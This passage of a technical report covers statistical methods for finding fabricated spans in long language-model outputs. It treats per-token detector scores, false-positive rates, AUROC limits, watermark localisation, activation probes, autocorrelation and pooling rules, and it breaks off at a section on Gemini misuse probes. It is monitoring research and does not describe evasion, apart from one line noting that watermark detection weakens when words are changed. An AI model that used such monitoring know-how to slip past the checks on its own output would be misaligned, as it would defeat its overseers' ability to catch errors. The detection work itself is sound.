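# Statistical methods for locating where a long model output goes wrong

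## From per-token scores to a verdict on a long output

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Parts of that output may have no support in the facts or in a source the user supplied. Most papers call such content hallucination; this report calls it fabrication. Researchers have built detectors that give every token a suspicion score, which is higher when the detector rates the token as more likely to belong to a fabricated passage. Some of these detectors use the model's internal activations, and similar detectors look for deceptive passages. A person reading a long answer needs to know whether to trust it and which lines to check, and turning thousands of token scores into that verdict is a statistical problem. Much of the theory is decades old and comes from fields like industrial quality control, but its application to model outputs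 is recent and still patchy.

Suppose a 2,000-token answer (roughly 1,500 words) is sound except for one invented citation, ten tokens long, and a detector scores every token. Assume that its scores on sound tokens follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that its scores on the ten invented tokens follow the same curve shifted up by 1.8, and that all the scores are independent. Real detectors' scores are not independent, and sometimes they are far from it. The shift of 1.8 makes this detector about as good as the good published ones.

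### Whether, where and how much

A user can ask whether an answer contains any fabrication, where the fabrication is, or how much of the text it takes up. In the example, the correct replies might be "yes", "tokens 1,204 to 1,213" and "0.5%". A method can do well on one of these questions and fail on another, even though they seem to differ only in resolution.

*ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of fabrications in answers that models write with the help of external tools, scores detection and location separately. For detection, a detector only has to flag a response that contains a bad span, so it earns full credit on the example answer even if it flags the answer because of a sound sentence. For location, the predicted span and the true span must have an intersection over union (the text in both spans divided by the text in either) above 0.75. A prediction that covers the whole 10-token citation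 plus three extra tokens passes, at 10/13 or 0.77, but a 10-token prediction that starts two tokens late fails, at 8/12 or 0.67.

The gap between "whether" and "where" is more than a matter of scoring rules. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, proved that it exists for text watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in a model's word choice. They consider a text of $n$ tokens in which about $n^{1-p}$ tokens carry a mark. A larger $q$ makes each mark fainter, and a larger $\alpha$ means more rare words, which give a single token more chance to stand out. For long texts, and up to boundary cases, a test can tell that marks exist somewhere exactly when

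$$\max\{p+q,\; 2p+q-\alpha\} < 1 .$$

Identifying even one marked token, with the share of false picks going to zero, requires $p<\alpha$ and $p+q<1$, which is a smaller region. For instance, when $p=0.2$, $q=0.3$ and $\alpha=0$, it is possible to detect that marked tokens are present but not to reliably identify any of them, because many faint signals add up to a convincing total even though no single token stands out. Sorting every token correctly into marked and unmarked is impossible across the whole range. Both results on location apply only to rules that judge each token by its own score. Methods that pool neighbouring tokens might do better, and they are the natural thing to try when the bad tokens form a run.

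Estimating how much of an output is affected is a separate problem. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, built a 5,454-token document in which 36.8% of the tokens carried a detectable mark. At 95% confidence, their method certified that at least 15.9% did. This establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the document contains marked tokens, and gives a usable if cautious figure for how many. Yet in the best 128-token window, the method could certify only 1.6%, or two tokens.

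Many outputs can contain a fabrication even when only a small share of tokens is fabricated. *BALTO* (2026) found that fabricated tokens made up an average of 2.77% of each response when the model Qwen3-8B answered financial questions. When the model answered the same question eight times, at least one of the eight answers contained a fabrication in 94.7% of cases. The pattern is similar in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported spans. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports that 4.16% of the tokens in RAGTruth's test set are bad, but 943 of the 2,700 answers, or 35%, contain a bad span.

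### What a high score is worth

Suppose token 800 in the example scores 2.5. Whether that is alarming depends on how often sound text produces such a score. The distribution of a statistic on clean outputs, meaning outputs with no bad span, is its null distribution. If $F_0(y)$ is the probability of a value up to $y$ under that distribution, the p-value of an observed score $y$ is

$$p = 1 - F_0(y),$$

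the probability that clean text would score at least that high. For a score of 2.5 it is 0.006. This is not the probability that the token is sound: among the example's 1,990 sound tokens, about twelve will reach 2.5 by luck.

The detector flags every token that scores above a threshold. At a threshold of 2.33, it flags 1% of sound tokens, so the false-positive rate is 1% per token. Power is the probability of flagging a real error at a stated false-positive rate, and here it is 30% for each invented token. On average, the detector flags three of the ten invented tokens and twenty sound ones, so about 13% of its flags fall on invented tokens.

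The same reasoning works for a passage. Suppose a reader distrusts the citation before seeing any scores and adds up its ten values. On clean text that total has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$. The citation's expected total is 18, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean and gives a p-value of about six in a billion. This is very strong evidence, provided that the reader picked the passage beforehand. A program that tries all 1,991 ten-token windows and keeps the one with the highest total has 1,991 chances to find a high total by luck, and its p-value must account for them.

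### Per token, per output, per run of clean text

"A false-positive rate of 1%" has no meaning until someone names the item. If the rate per token is $\alpha$ and the scores are independent, a clean output of $L$ tokens triggers at least one false alarm with probability

$$\beta = 1-(1-\alpha)^L, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \alpha = 1-(1-\beta)^{1/L} \approx \beta/L$$

when $\beta$ is small. For a monitor that runs while the model writes, a more natural unit is the average run length, the mean number of clean tokens between false alarms, which equals $1/\alpha$. Itkin gives the conversion for answers of about 120 tokens: a 1% rate per answer demands a rate near 0.0001 per token (0.000084, to be exact).

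| False-positive rate per token | Clean tokens between false alarms | Clean 120-token outputs flagged | Clean 2,000-token outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 70% | nearly all |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 11% | 86% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 0.000005 | 200,000 | 0.06% | 1.0% |

The choice of unit matters enormously for the example. At 1% per token, the chance that at least one of the ten invented tokens crosses the threshold is 97%, but practically every clean answer of the same length sets off an alarm too. To hold the rate at 1% per *output*, the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to about 4.42. Now the chance that any of the ten crosses it is 4%. (Judging tokens one by one wastes most of the evidence in a run of ten, which is the case for pooling.)

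These figures assume that scores are independent, which can make them too low or too high depending on the detector. When neighbouring scores rise and fall together, false alarms cluster, so fewer clean outputs get flagged than the table implies. Whatever the dependence, the false-alarm rate per output never exceeds $L\alpha$. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) uses the same bound for tests on intervals, where $n$ tests, each with false-positive rate $\tau$, give a rate of at most $n\tau$ for the document. Setting thresholds by this bound is safe, but under strong dependence they can be much stricter than necessary, which reduces power.

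A 120-token answer is too short to show a run of 10,000 tokens, so Itkin measured the average run length by joining all 1,757 clean RAGTruth answers into one long stream and dividing its length by the number of separate alarms. This measure suits a monitor that runs continuously. Someone who reviews finished answers probably cares more about the false-alarm rate per output. At a rate of 1%, a service that produces 10,000 clean answers a day sends its reviewers 100 false flags a day.

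### Why AUROC over tokens does not settle the matter

Papers on token-level detectors mostly report AUROC, the probability that a random bad token scores above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The example's detector has an AUROC of 0.90, which is close to published results. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports between 0.874 and 0.900 for its detector on four benchmarks. So a detector with a respectable AUROC can still have just a 4% chance of catching the citation, at least when the verdict is based on single tokens.

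Part of the problem is that bad tokens are rare, which AUROC doesn't reflect. It compares one bad token with one clean token, so it comes out the same whether clean tokens outnumber bad ones by two to one or by two hundred to one. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a detector for the first token of each fabricated span reached an AUROC of 0.895, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.362. That area is roughly the share of flagged tokens that really are first tokens, averaged over thresholds. Random flagging would have scored 0.024, so the detector did about fifteen times better than chance, but on that average nearly two in three of its flags were wrong. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for fabricated spans, avoids measures that the large majority of clean tokens can inflate and relies on F1, which combines precision and recall on the bad tokens alone.

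Token-level AUROC has limits beyond the rarity of errors. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* computes it only on answers that contain an error, so the result carries no information about false alarms on clean answers. Even with clean answers included, AUROC sets no threshold and does not group tokens by output, so it cannot show how well a detector decides whether an output contains an error. As a measure of how well a detector locates errors, it ignores token position. Shuffling all the tokens, each with its score and label, would break up every span but leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC also depends only on the ranking of scores, so it cannot show whether they add up to a sensible estimate of how much of the output is wrong. Itkin makes a related complaint about speed. With thresholds set for one false alarm per 100 clean tokens, the trained detectors in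 that study caught between 21% and 40% of fabrications, which an AUROC over tokens does not reveal.

### Watermarks as a test bed

Most of these difficulties would shrink if the null distribution were known, and for watermarked text it nearly is. In the scheme that Blanchet and colleagues analyse, a secret key and the few preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom number $U_w$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate next token $w$. The model assigns each candidate a probability $P_w$ and writes the one with the largest $\log(U_w)/P_w$. Averaged over the random numbers, each candidate still appears with its original probability, but the tokens that the model writes tend to have high numbers. With two equally likely candidates, the average is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers. If a person wrote the token, its number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and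 1, whatever the subject or style. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral in December 2026, compares this to replaying a secret sequence of coin flips. An ordinary coin matches twelve of them with probability $2^{-12}$, about 1 in 4,000, which can be calculated without a sample of ordinary coins. Researchers can therefore test methods for finding watermarked passages by pasting such passages into human text, where they know which tokens are watermarked.

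Google and Anthropic have also deployed the technique commercially. OpenAI announced it in October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, calling it an early technology with significant limitations. Published power figures usually come with a length and a false-positive rate. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector finds the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1% per passage. Mistral gives 91–95% for 256-token outputs at a target of 0.1%. In these tests the model wrote the entire passage with the watermark on, which is a much easier case than ten bad tokens among 2,000.

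Even in watermark detection, the scores of unwatermarked text can differ from what theory predicts. Repeated phrases reuse the same pseudorandom numbers, so a naive count includes the same chance result more than once. *ByteMark* (2026) found that a threshold with a nominal false-positive rate of 2.28% flagged 5.1% of human-written Chinese texts. Counting each repeated context only once brought the rate to between 1.9% and 2.4% on all five collections of text it tried. *TANGO* (2026), which describes a watermark for models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing left to right, found an error in the safer direction, with natural text scoring lower than predicted. Random tokens had a mean score of −0.07, close to the predicted 0, but natural text averaged −0.46 because nearby tokens in real prose are correlated.

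Fabrication detection has no equivalent of a watermark key, so the null distribution has to be estimated from outputs that people have checked and found clean. It depends on the detector, the model and probably the subject. Verifying a small false-positive rate then takes many clean texts. *TANGO* flagged none of 500 unmarked texts at a threshold where a normal distribution would give a rate of 0.003%, but the count alone only puts the 95% upper limit at 0.74%. The near-independence of token scores does not carry over from watermarking either. Scores of adjacent unmarked tokens had a correlation of 0.0045 in the document that He and colleagues built, compared with 0.94 for one of Itkin's fabrication detectors on clean text. Fabricated spans are also shorter, averaging about 11 tokens in RAGTruth, while the marked passages in He and colleagues' document had target lengths of 512 to 1,024.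 Finally, annotators have to judge where a fabrication begins, whereas the generation record shows exactly where a watermark does.

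## What per-token scores contain and how they depend on each other

The example so far assumes that every invented token raises the score by the same amount and that all scores are independent. How far real scores depart from these assumptions depends largely on where they come from. Most detectors compute scores from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, the model's internal activations, or a comparison between the output and a source text.

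### The model's own probabilities

Before it writes a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the token it then writes had probability $p$, that token's perplexity is $1/p$. Entropy takes in the whole set of probabilities, whichever token the model ends up writing:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v .$$

Suppose the model is about to write the author's surname in the invented citation, and four surnames have a probability of 0.25 each. The entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and the perplexity is 4 whichever surname the model writes. If the surname takes two tokens, the second might have a probability of 0.98, because few names begin with the first. At the second token, entropy then drops to about 0.10 and perplexity to 1.02, although the name is still false.

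In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) argue that entropy rises during fabrication because the context no longer narrows the choice to a few plausible tokens. That seems right, but these scores measure uncertainty about the next token, not error. Entropy can be high when two phrasings are equally good, and a model can give a false statement a very high probability.

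### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. The simplest kind is linear. If $h_i$ is the vector of activations at token $i$, the probe computes

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so a linear probe adds almost no cost. The hard part is getting labels for individual tokens to train it on.

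Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, avoided this problem by labelling entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of whole claims. An entity occupies specific tokens, and a web search can often verify it. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and built LongFact++, which is about ten times as large. It has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 prompts that ask for citations, and 500 about well-known court cases. Several models answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then identified the entities in each answer, searched the web, and marked each entity as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable entities as fabricated.

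These labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them, but it also marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as fabricated.

Another difficulty is that some tokens in a false entity are fine. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, so a probe shouldn't have to score every token highly. The loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, therefore has a per-token term and a span-maximum term:

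$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s,\ \max_{i\in s} p_i\Big).$$

The label $y_i$ of token $i$ and the label $y_s$ of entity $s$ are 1 if fabricated and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\mathrm{BCE}(y,p)$ is $-\ln p$ when $y=1$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ when $y=0$. The weight $a_i$ is 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere, because far more tokens fall outside entities. During training $\omega$ moves from 0 to 1, so the per-token term dominates early and the span-maximum term dominates late.

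Suppose a fabricated entity has three tokens, which the probe scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The per-token penalties add up to 4.71 before weighting, but the span-maximum penalty is only 0.11. By the end of training, raising the two low scores would therefore barely reduce the loss. If the entity were sound, the span-maximum penalty for the same scores would be 2.30, so all of its tokens must score low to keep the penalty small. This loss favours a peak on one informative token over evenly raised scores across the segment.

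Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger probe that adjusts the model through LoRA, a set of small trainable additions to its weights. The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B, with the AUROC first in each cell, followed by the power at a 10% false-positive rate. The item is the entity, except on MATH, where it is the whole answer.

| Test set | Entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
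| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.712, 30% | 0.867, 65% | 0.905, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.647, 24% | 0.873, 65% | 0.906, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842, 55% | 0.948, 86% | 0.983, 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.689, 32% | 0.864, 69% | 0.875, 65% |

Semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached an AUROC of only 0.714 on LongFact and required much more computation. The probes also transferred fairly well between models. Testing a LoRA probe on another model's answers typically changed the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. Transfer from short answers to long ones was worse, with an AUROC about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers.

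These figures are for an easier task than monitoring. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, and the labelling procedure had already marked each entity's start and end. Tokens outside entities are ignored. Even with those marks, an answer with 50 sound entities would receive five false flags on average at this threshold, and the LoRA probe would miss more than a quarter of the fabricated entities. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for deployment. When they cut off an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the short questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. But the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, so it lost more than half of its correct answers.

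### Comparison with a source text

If the user has supplied a document, a detector can check the output against it. The simplest score records whether each word of the output occurs in the document. Another uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a separate model estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) tested both on RAGTruth. Word overlap had an AUROC of 0.597, and the best NLI score had 0.641. A logistic regression that combined 33 features, including these, reached 0.730.

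NLI judges whole sentences, so every token in a sentence gets the same score, and one wrong number makes the entire sentence look suspicious. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band et al., 2025) similarly uses probes to score each claim in an answer, then copies the score to all of the claim's tokens. Either method can direct a reader to the right sentence or claim, but can't show where inside it the error lies. The copied scores also count as only one measurement, however many tokens share them.

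On RAGTruth, comparing the answer with its source seems to work much better than probing activations. Itkin's linear probes on the activations of two of the models that wrote the answers reached AUROCs of only 0.543 and 0.574, and searching all 32 layers of one of these models found nothing better. Itkin concludes that the activations do not reliably encode whether a token is fabricated. I don't expect that to hold in general, given what Obeso and colleagues found. RAGTruth's errors are departures from a supplied document, whereas the errors Obeso and colleagues studied are mostly false statements about the world. Itkin also scored every word, while they took the maximum over marked entities.

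### How long fabricated spans are

Itkin counted 13,277 fabricated spans in RAGTruth's 17,790 answers, with a median length of 5 words and a mean of 9.4. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) measured span length in the models' own tokens and found medians between 6 and 8, depending on the model.

A two-state Markov chain gives a simple description of the labels. Each token is either sound or fabricated, and the probability of each state depends only on the state of the token before it. Itkin estimates that a fabricated token follows a sound one with probability 0.006 and follows another fabricated one with probability $q = 0.902$. A span then has length $k$ with probability $q^{k-1}(1-q)$, and its mean length is

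$$\frac{1}{1-q} = \frac{1}{0.098} \approx 10.2 \text{ tokens}.$$

The average of about 11 tokens given earlier comes from a second fit, in Itkin's study of onset detection, with probabilities of 0.0044 and 0.907. The chain with $q=0.902$ implies the following distribution of lengths:

| Length of span | Share of spans in RAGTruth | Share implied by the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10.5% | 9.8% |
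| 2–5 tokens | 40.6% | 30.5% |
| 6–20 tokens | 39.8% | 47.0% |
| More than 20 tokens | 9.2% | 12.7% |

The chain predicts too few spans of two to five tokens. It also implies a standard deviation in span length of 9.7 tokens, compared with 14.8 in the data, so a small number of real spans must be very long. In the onset study, Itkin let the probabilities depend on up to four previous tokens, and each added token improved the fit by less than 0.35%. That supports using the chain to predict the next label, but four tokens of history provide little information about the longest spans. A method built on the chain will probably underestimate how much span lengths vary.

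Span lengths also vary with the task. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) examined 270 answers in which models reasoned about images, and the erroneous passages were typically 50 to 70 tokens long. Obeso and colleagues extracted both correct and incorrect entities from LongFact++ answers. Half of these entities were at most 5 tokens long, and 90% were at most 13.

### The first fabricated token stands out

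Snel and Oh recomputed the token probabilities of four open models on their RAGTruth answers and grouped the fabricated tokens by position within the span. For the first token, entropy and perplexity had AUROCs close to 0.8. For later tokens, every score they tried had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5. This may be because, as in the surname example, the rest of a false name is predictable once it has begun. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* found the same pattern in reasoning about images. Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the first wrong token, compared with 0.012 in the control group, and dropped sharply at the next token. The effect is an average, though, and Snel and Oh found that the first token was much easier to detect in some answers than in others.

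When Itkin used entropy to score every token in RAGTruth, the AUROC was only 0.551. Itkin attributes this to using a small substitute model, TinyLlama, in place of the models that wrote the answers. But the score may be low because entropy detects the first token of a fabricated span better than the later ones, and only roughly one in 9.4 fabricated tokens comes first. If first tokens have an AUROC of 0.80 and the others 0.52, the average over all of them is about 0.55, so the original models' entropy might not have done much better.

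Probes show a milder version of the effect. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, a probe that scored each token separately had an AUROC of 0.900 on first tokens and 0.716 on later ones. Han and colleagues' probes seem to show the opposite, working better on the last token of a claim than on the first. However, they feed each claim to the model as a separate sentence, so the model has processed the whole claim by the last token, while the first may come before anything false has appeared.

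Many methods for finding a segment assume that its scores are evenly raised. To see what a spike does to them, take $n$ independent bell-curve scores with standard deviation 1, and let $\delta_i$ be the upward shift at token $i$. A plain total lies $\sum\delta_i/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations above its mean on clean text. The best weighted total gives each token a weight proportional to its shift and lies $\sqrt{\sum\delta_i^2}$ above. These are equal only when all the shifts are equal. An AUROC of $A$ corresponds to a shift of $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For a ten-token span, this gives:

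| Score | First token alone | Plain total of ten | Best weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even shift of 1.8, as in the example | 1.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Probe (AUROC 0.900, then 0.716) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Entropy (AUROC 0.80, then 0.52) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Summing entropy over the whole span gives half as much evidence as the first token alone, because the other nine tokens add mostly noise. Summing the probe's scores still helps, but much less than it would with the even shift. A spike also makes the end of a span hard to locate, because the scores return to near normal long before the fabrication stops.

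A detector can turn the spike into something closer to a raised segment by combining evidence across tokens. Itkin did this with a recurrent network that carries information between tokens in both directions. Its average score rose from 0.45 just before a span to 0.65 at the twentieth token. Its AUROC was 0.840, compared with 0.730 for the logistic regression on the same features. However, this smoothing also makes neighbouring scores share much of their content.

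### Why ten scores can be worth little more than one

Autocorrelation measures that dependence. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between scores $k$ tokens apart on clean text. For the recurrent detector in Itkin's onset study, $\rho_1$ was 0.94 and the correlation time, $\tau = 1 + 2\sum_k \rho_k$, was about 22 tokens. In a long text, the average of $n$ such scores is about as precise as the average of $n/\tau$ independent ones, so averaging 2,000 scores is about as precise as averaging 91 independent ones.

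For a short passage the calculation needs one more step. If each score has standard deviation 1, the variance of a total of $n$ scores is

$$n\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right],$$

and dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the effective number of independent scores. Suppose that the correlation falls off as $\rho_k = 0.94^k$, which is an assumption, since the measured $\tau$ points to a somewhat faster decline at long distances. For ten tokens the bracket is 8.2, so ten scores are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

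In the citation example, the expected total of 18 was 5.7 standard deviations above the clean mean when the scores were independent. With this dependence, the standard deviation of the total rises from 3.2 to 9.1, so 18 is only 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The p-value rises from about six in a billion to 0.024, not much below the 0.036 for a single score of 1.8. Even the best weighting of the ten scores would barely improve on the plain total.

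This dependence is different from the persistence of the labels. Fabricated tokens come in runs, which makes pooling worthwhile. According to Itkin, knowing the previous token's label removes 76% of the uncertainty about the current one. Autocorrelation on clean text is persistence in the noise. When one score is high by chance, its neighbours tend to be high too, and the result looks just like a short fabricated span.

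The 0.94 correlation is for a smoothed score and doesn't necessarily hold for other detectors. Raw entropy, which has isolated spikes, may well be much less correlated from token to token. Each smoothed score already includes some of the evidence from neighbouring tokens, so adding the scores counts much of the same evidence again. A detector with a better per-token AUROC can therefore gain less from pooling than a weaker one whose errors are closer to independent.

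Villani and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate of their test falls exponentially with the length of the output, but their proof assumes that the entropies of a sound answer are independent draws from one distribution. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true and expect it to hold approximately. If the entropies had a correlation time of even 5 tokens, a 100-token answer would provide about as much evidence about its mean entropy as 20 independent tokens, and the guarantee for 100 independent tokens would be far too optimistic.

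## Averages, maxima and windows: reducing many scores to one

A detector gives each token a score, but a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer requires a single score to compare with a threshold. Pooling combines the token scores into that single score. The choice of pooling rule can matter more than the choice of detector. In the running example, with a false-positive rate of 1% per answer, changing the pooling rule raises the chance of catching the invented citation from 3% to over 90%.

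### Five pooling rules

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the suspicion scores of an output's $n$ tokens. The simplest rules are the mean and the maximum:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i s_i .$$

The top-$k$ mean averages the $k$ highest scores. If $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the scores in descending order, it equals

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k s_{(j)} ,$$

which is the maximum when $k=1$ and the mean when $k=n$. The softmax-weighted mean moves between the same two extremes more smoothly, by giving each token a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

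$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}\,s_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}} .$$

A high temperature $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one puts almost all the weight on the highest score. Attention probes use a similar formula but learn the weights separately from the scores.

The last rule averages the scores in every window of $w$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. This is the maximum of rolling means:

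$$\max_{1\le t\le n-w+1}\;\frac1w\sum_{i=t}^{t+w-1}s_i .$$

It is the only one of the five that depends on the order of the tokens, so the other four can't use the fact that fabricated tokens come in runs.

Averaging all the scores works well when the evidence is spread over the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared these rules on probes that judge whether a conversation could lead to substantial harm. The mean, softmax and attention probes did best. The two rules based on a maximum came close only on a medical dataset, where a few specific words may be enough to decide. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) found something similar for complete responses with unsafe content, where the mean had an AUROC of 0.982 and the maximum of rolling means had 0.971. When a long answer contains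 a ten-token fabrication, the evidence is mostly concentrated in those few tokens instead.

### The invented citation under each rule

In the running example, ten of the 2,000 tokens have scores shifted up by 1.8. Suppose we set each rule's threshold so that the rule flags 1% of clean 2,000-token answers.

| Pooling rule | Chance of flagging the answer with the invented citation |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3% |
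| Maximum | 5% |
| Mean of the 20 highest scores | about 9% |
| Maximum of 40-token rolling means | about a third |
| Maximum of 10-token rolling means | over 90% |

The citation adds 18 to the sum of the scores, which raises their mean by 0.009. On clean answers the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2000}\approx 0.022$, so the shift is only 0.4 standard deviations. This loss of signal is called dilution. A fabrication of this strength would have to be about 58 tokens long to have an even chance of being caught by the mean.

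The maximum avoids dilution but uses at most one of the ten invented tokens' scores. Its threshold is 4.42, as before, and most invented tokens score far below that. (The 4% given earlier was the chance that an invented token crosses the threshold. The 5% here also includes false alarms from sound tokens.) Averaging the 20 highest scores helps a little, but most of those 20 are sound tokens that scored high by chance. Sound tokens also dominate softmax weighting. At $T=1$ an invented token gets about six times the weight of a sound one, but the ten together hold only 3% of the total.

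The average of a ten-token window that covers exactly the citation is still 5.7 standard deviations above the mean, as calculated earlier, while the threshold for the highest of all 1,991 windows is only about 4.3. This advantage depends on choosing the right length, because a 40-token window also includes 30 sound tokens, and its average is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Trying many lengths avoids guessing, but every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. The advantage also shrinks or disappears if the scores are strongly autocorrelated or, like entropy, spike at the first fabricated token.

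The maximum's other weakness is its sensitivity to isolated spikes on sound tokens. A detector might give a rare surname a high score whether or not it is correct. Such spikes can be more common in real scores than they would be under a bell curve. If one sound token in 5,000 scored above 4.42, the maximum would flag about a third of clean 2,000-token answers instead of 1%. A ten-token window is much less sensitive to these spikes, because a lone token would need a score of nearly 14 to push the window's average over its threshold. Such a token would barely change the mean of the whole answer.

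### The effect of length

So far every answer has had the same length. In practice lengths vary, and a threshold that suits short outputs can fail badly on long ones. Take independent bell-curve scores and a maximum threshold that flags 5% of clean 200-token outputs, which is about 3.5. A clean 20,000-token output consists of a hundred stretches of 200 tokens, and it stays below the threshold only if all hundred do. The false-positive rate is therefore

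$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994 .$$

The threshold can rise with length to keep the rate at 5%. It only has to rise slightly, but the power against a span of fixed length drops. The table gives the chance of flagging an output with ten invented tokens when both rules' thresholds are adjusted for length.

| Tokens in output | Clean outputs flagged if the maximum's threshold stays at 3.5 | Maximum's threshold for 5% | Power of the maximum | Power of the mean |
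|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 3.48 | 41% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 4.05 | 16% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 99.4% | 4.56 | 8% | 6% |

At 20,000 tokens, both rules are barely better than flagging 5% of outputs at random. The ten-token window, with its threshold adjusted in the same way, would still catch about nine in ten.

If thresholds set on short outputs are kept for long ones, the mean misses fabrications, whereas the maximum raises false alarms. The mean's threshold on 200-token outputs is 0.116. Over 20,000 tokens, random variation in the scores averages out, so a clean output almost never reaches that threshold, but neither does one with a short fabrication. An output would need about 1,300 fabricated tokens to reach it.

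Length inflation also affects windowed scores, such as those Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used in *Deep Think with Confidence* to pick out the good solutions among many that a model writes for the same mathematical problem. They argued that averaging confidence over a whole solution hides the point where the reasoning breaks down. One of their scores is the lowest average confidence over any 2,048-token window, which is the maximum of rolling means with the sign reversed. (Lowest Span Confidence applies a similar idea to fabricated spans.) Another of their scores averages the lowest 10% of windows. When they kept only the best tenth of 512 solutions by this second score, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on one competition rose from 69.6% under a plain majority vote to 79.5%, but Qwen3-32B's did not improve.

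*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) re-examined the lowest-window score on 8,000 solutions from a small reasoning model and found that it mostly measures solution length. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the score separated correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring shorter solutions gave 0.715. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length explains, the AUROC fell to 0.486, no better than chance. The result was similar on easier school problems, although most of those solutions were too short to fill more than one window.

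Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so this could reflect a real loss of confidence. To rule that out, Mallappa followed individual solutions as they grew. Between the first 2,048 and the first 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74 on MATH500. When the tokens of the same solutions were shuffled, it fell by only 0.15. The difference comes from autocorrelation. Averaging 2,048 independent scores divides their standard deviation by about 45, so the lowest average barely changes as the text grows. In the original order, confidence drifts slowly, and averaging does not remove the drifts.

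A threshold calculated by assuming independence is therefore generally safe only for a maximum over single tokens. For an average over a long window, that assumption understates the noise, so the threshold may be far too low. Mallappa tested only one 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The size of the effect may differ for other models or tasks, but it should appear in any score that drifts slowly.

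### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

The clearest test of pooling rules at extreme lengths comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). Its probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They screen prompts for misuse rather than check outputs for fabrication, but the statistical problem is similar because in both cases a short bad passage sits somewhere in a very long text.

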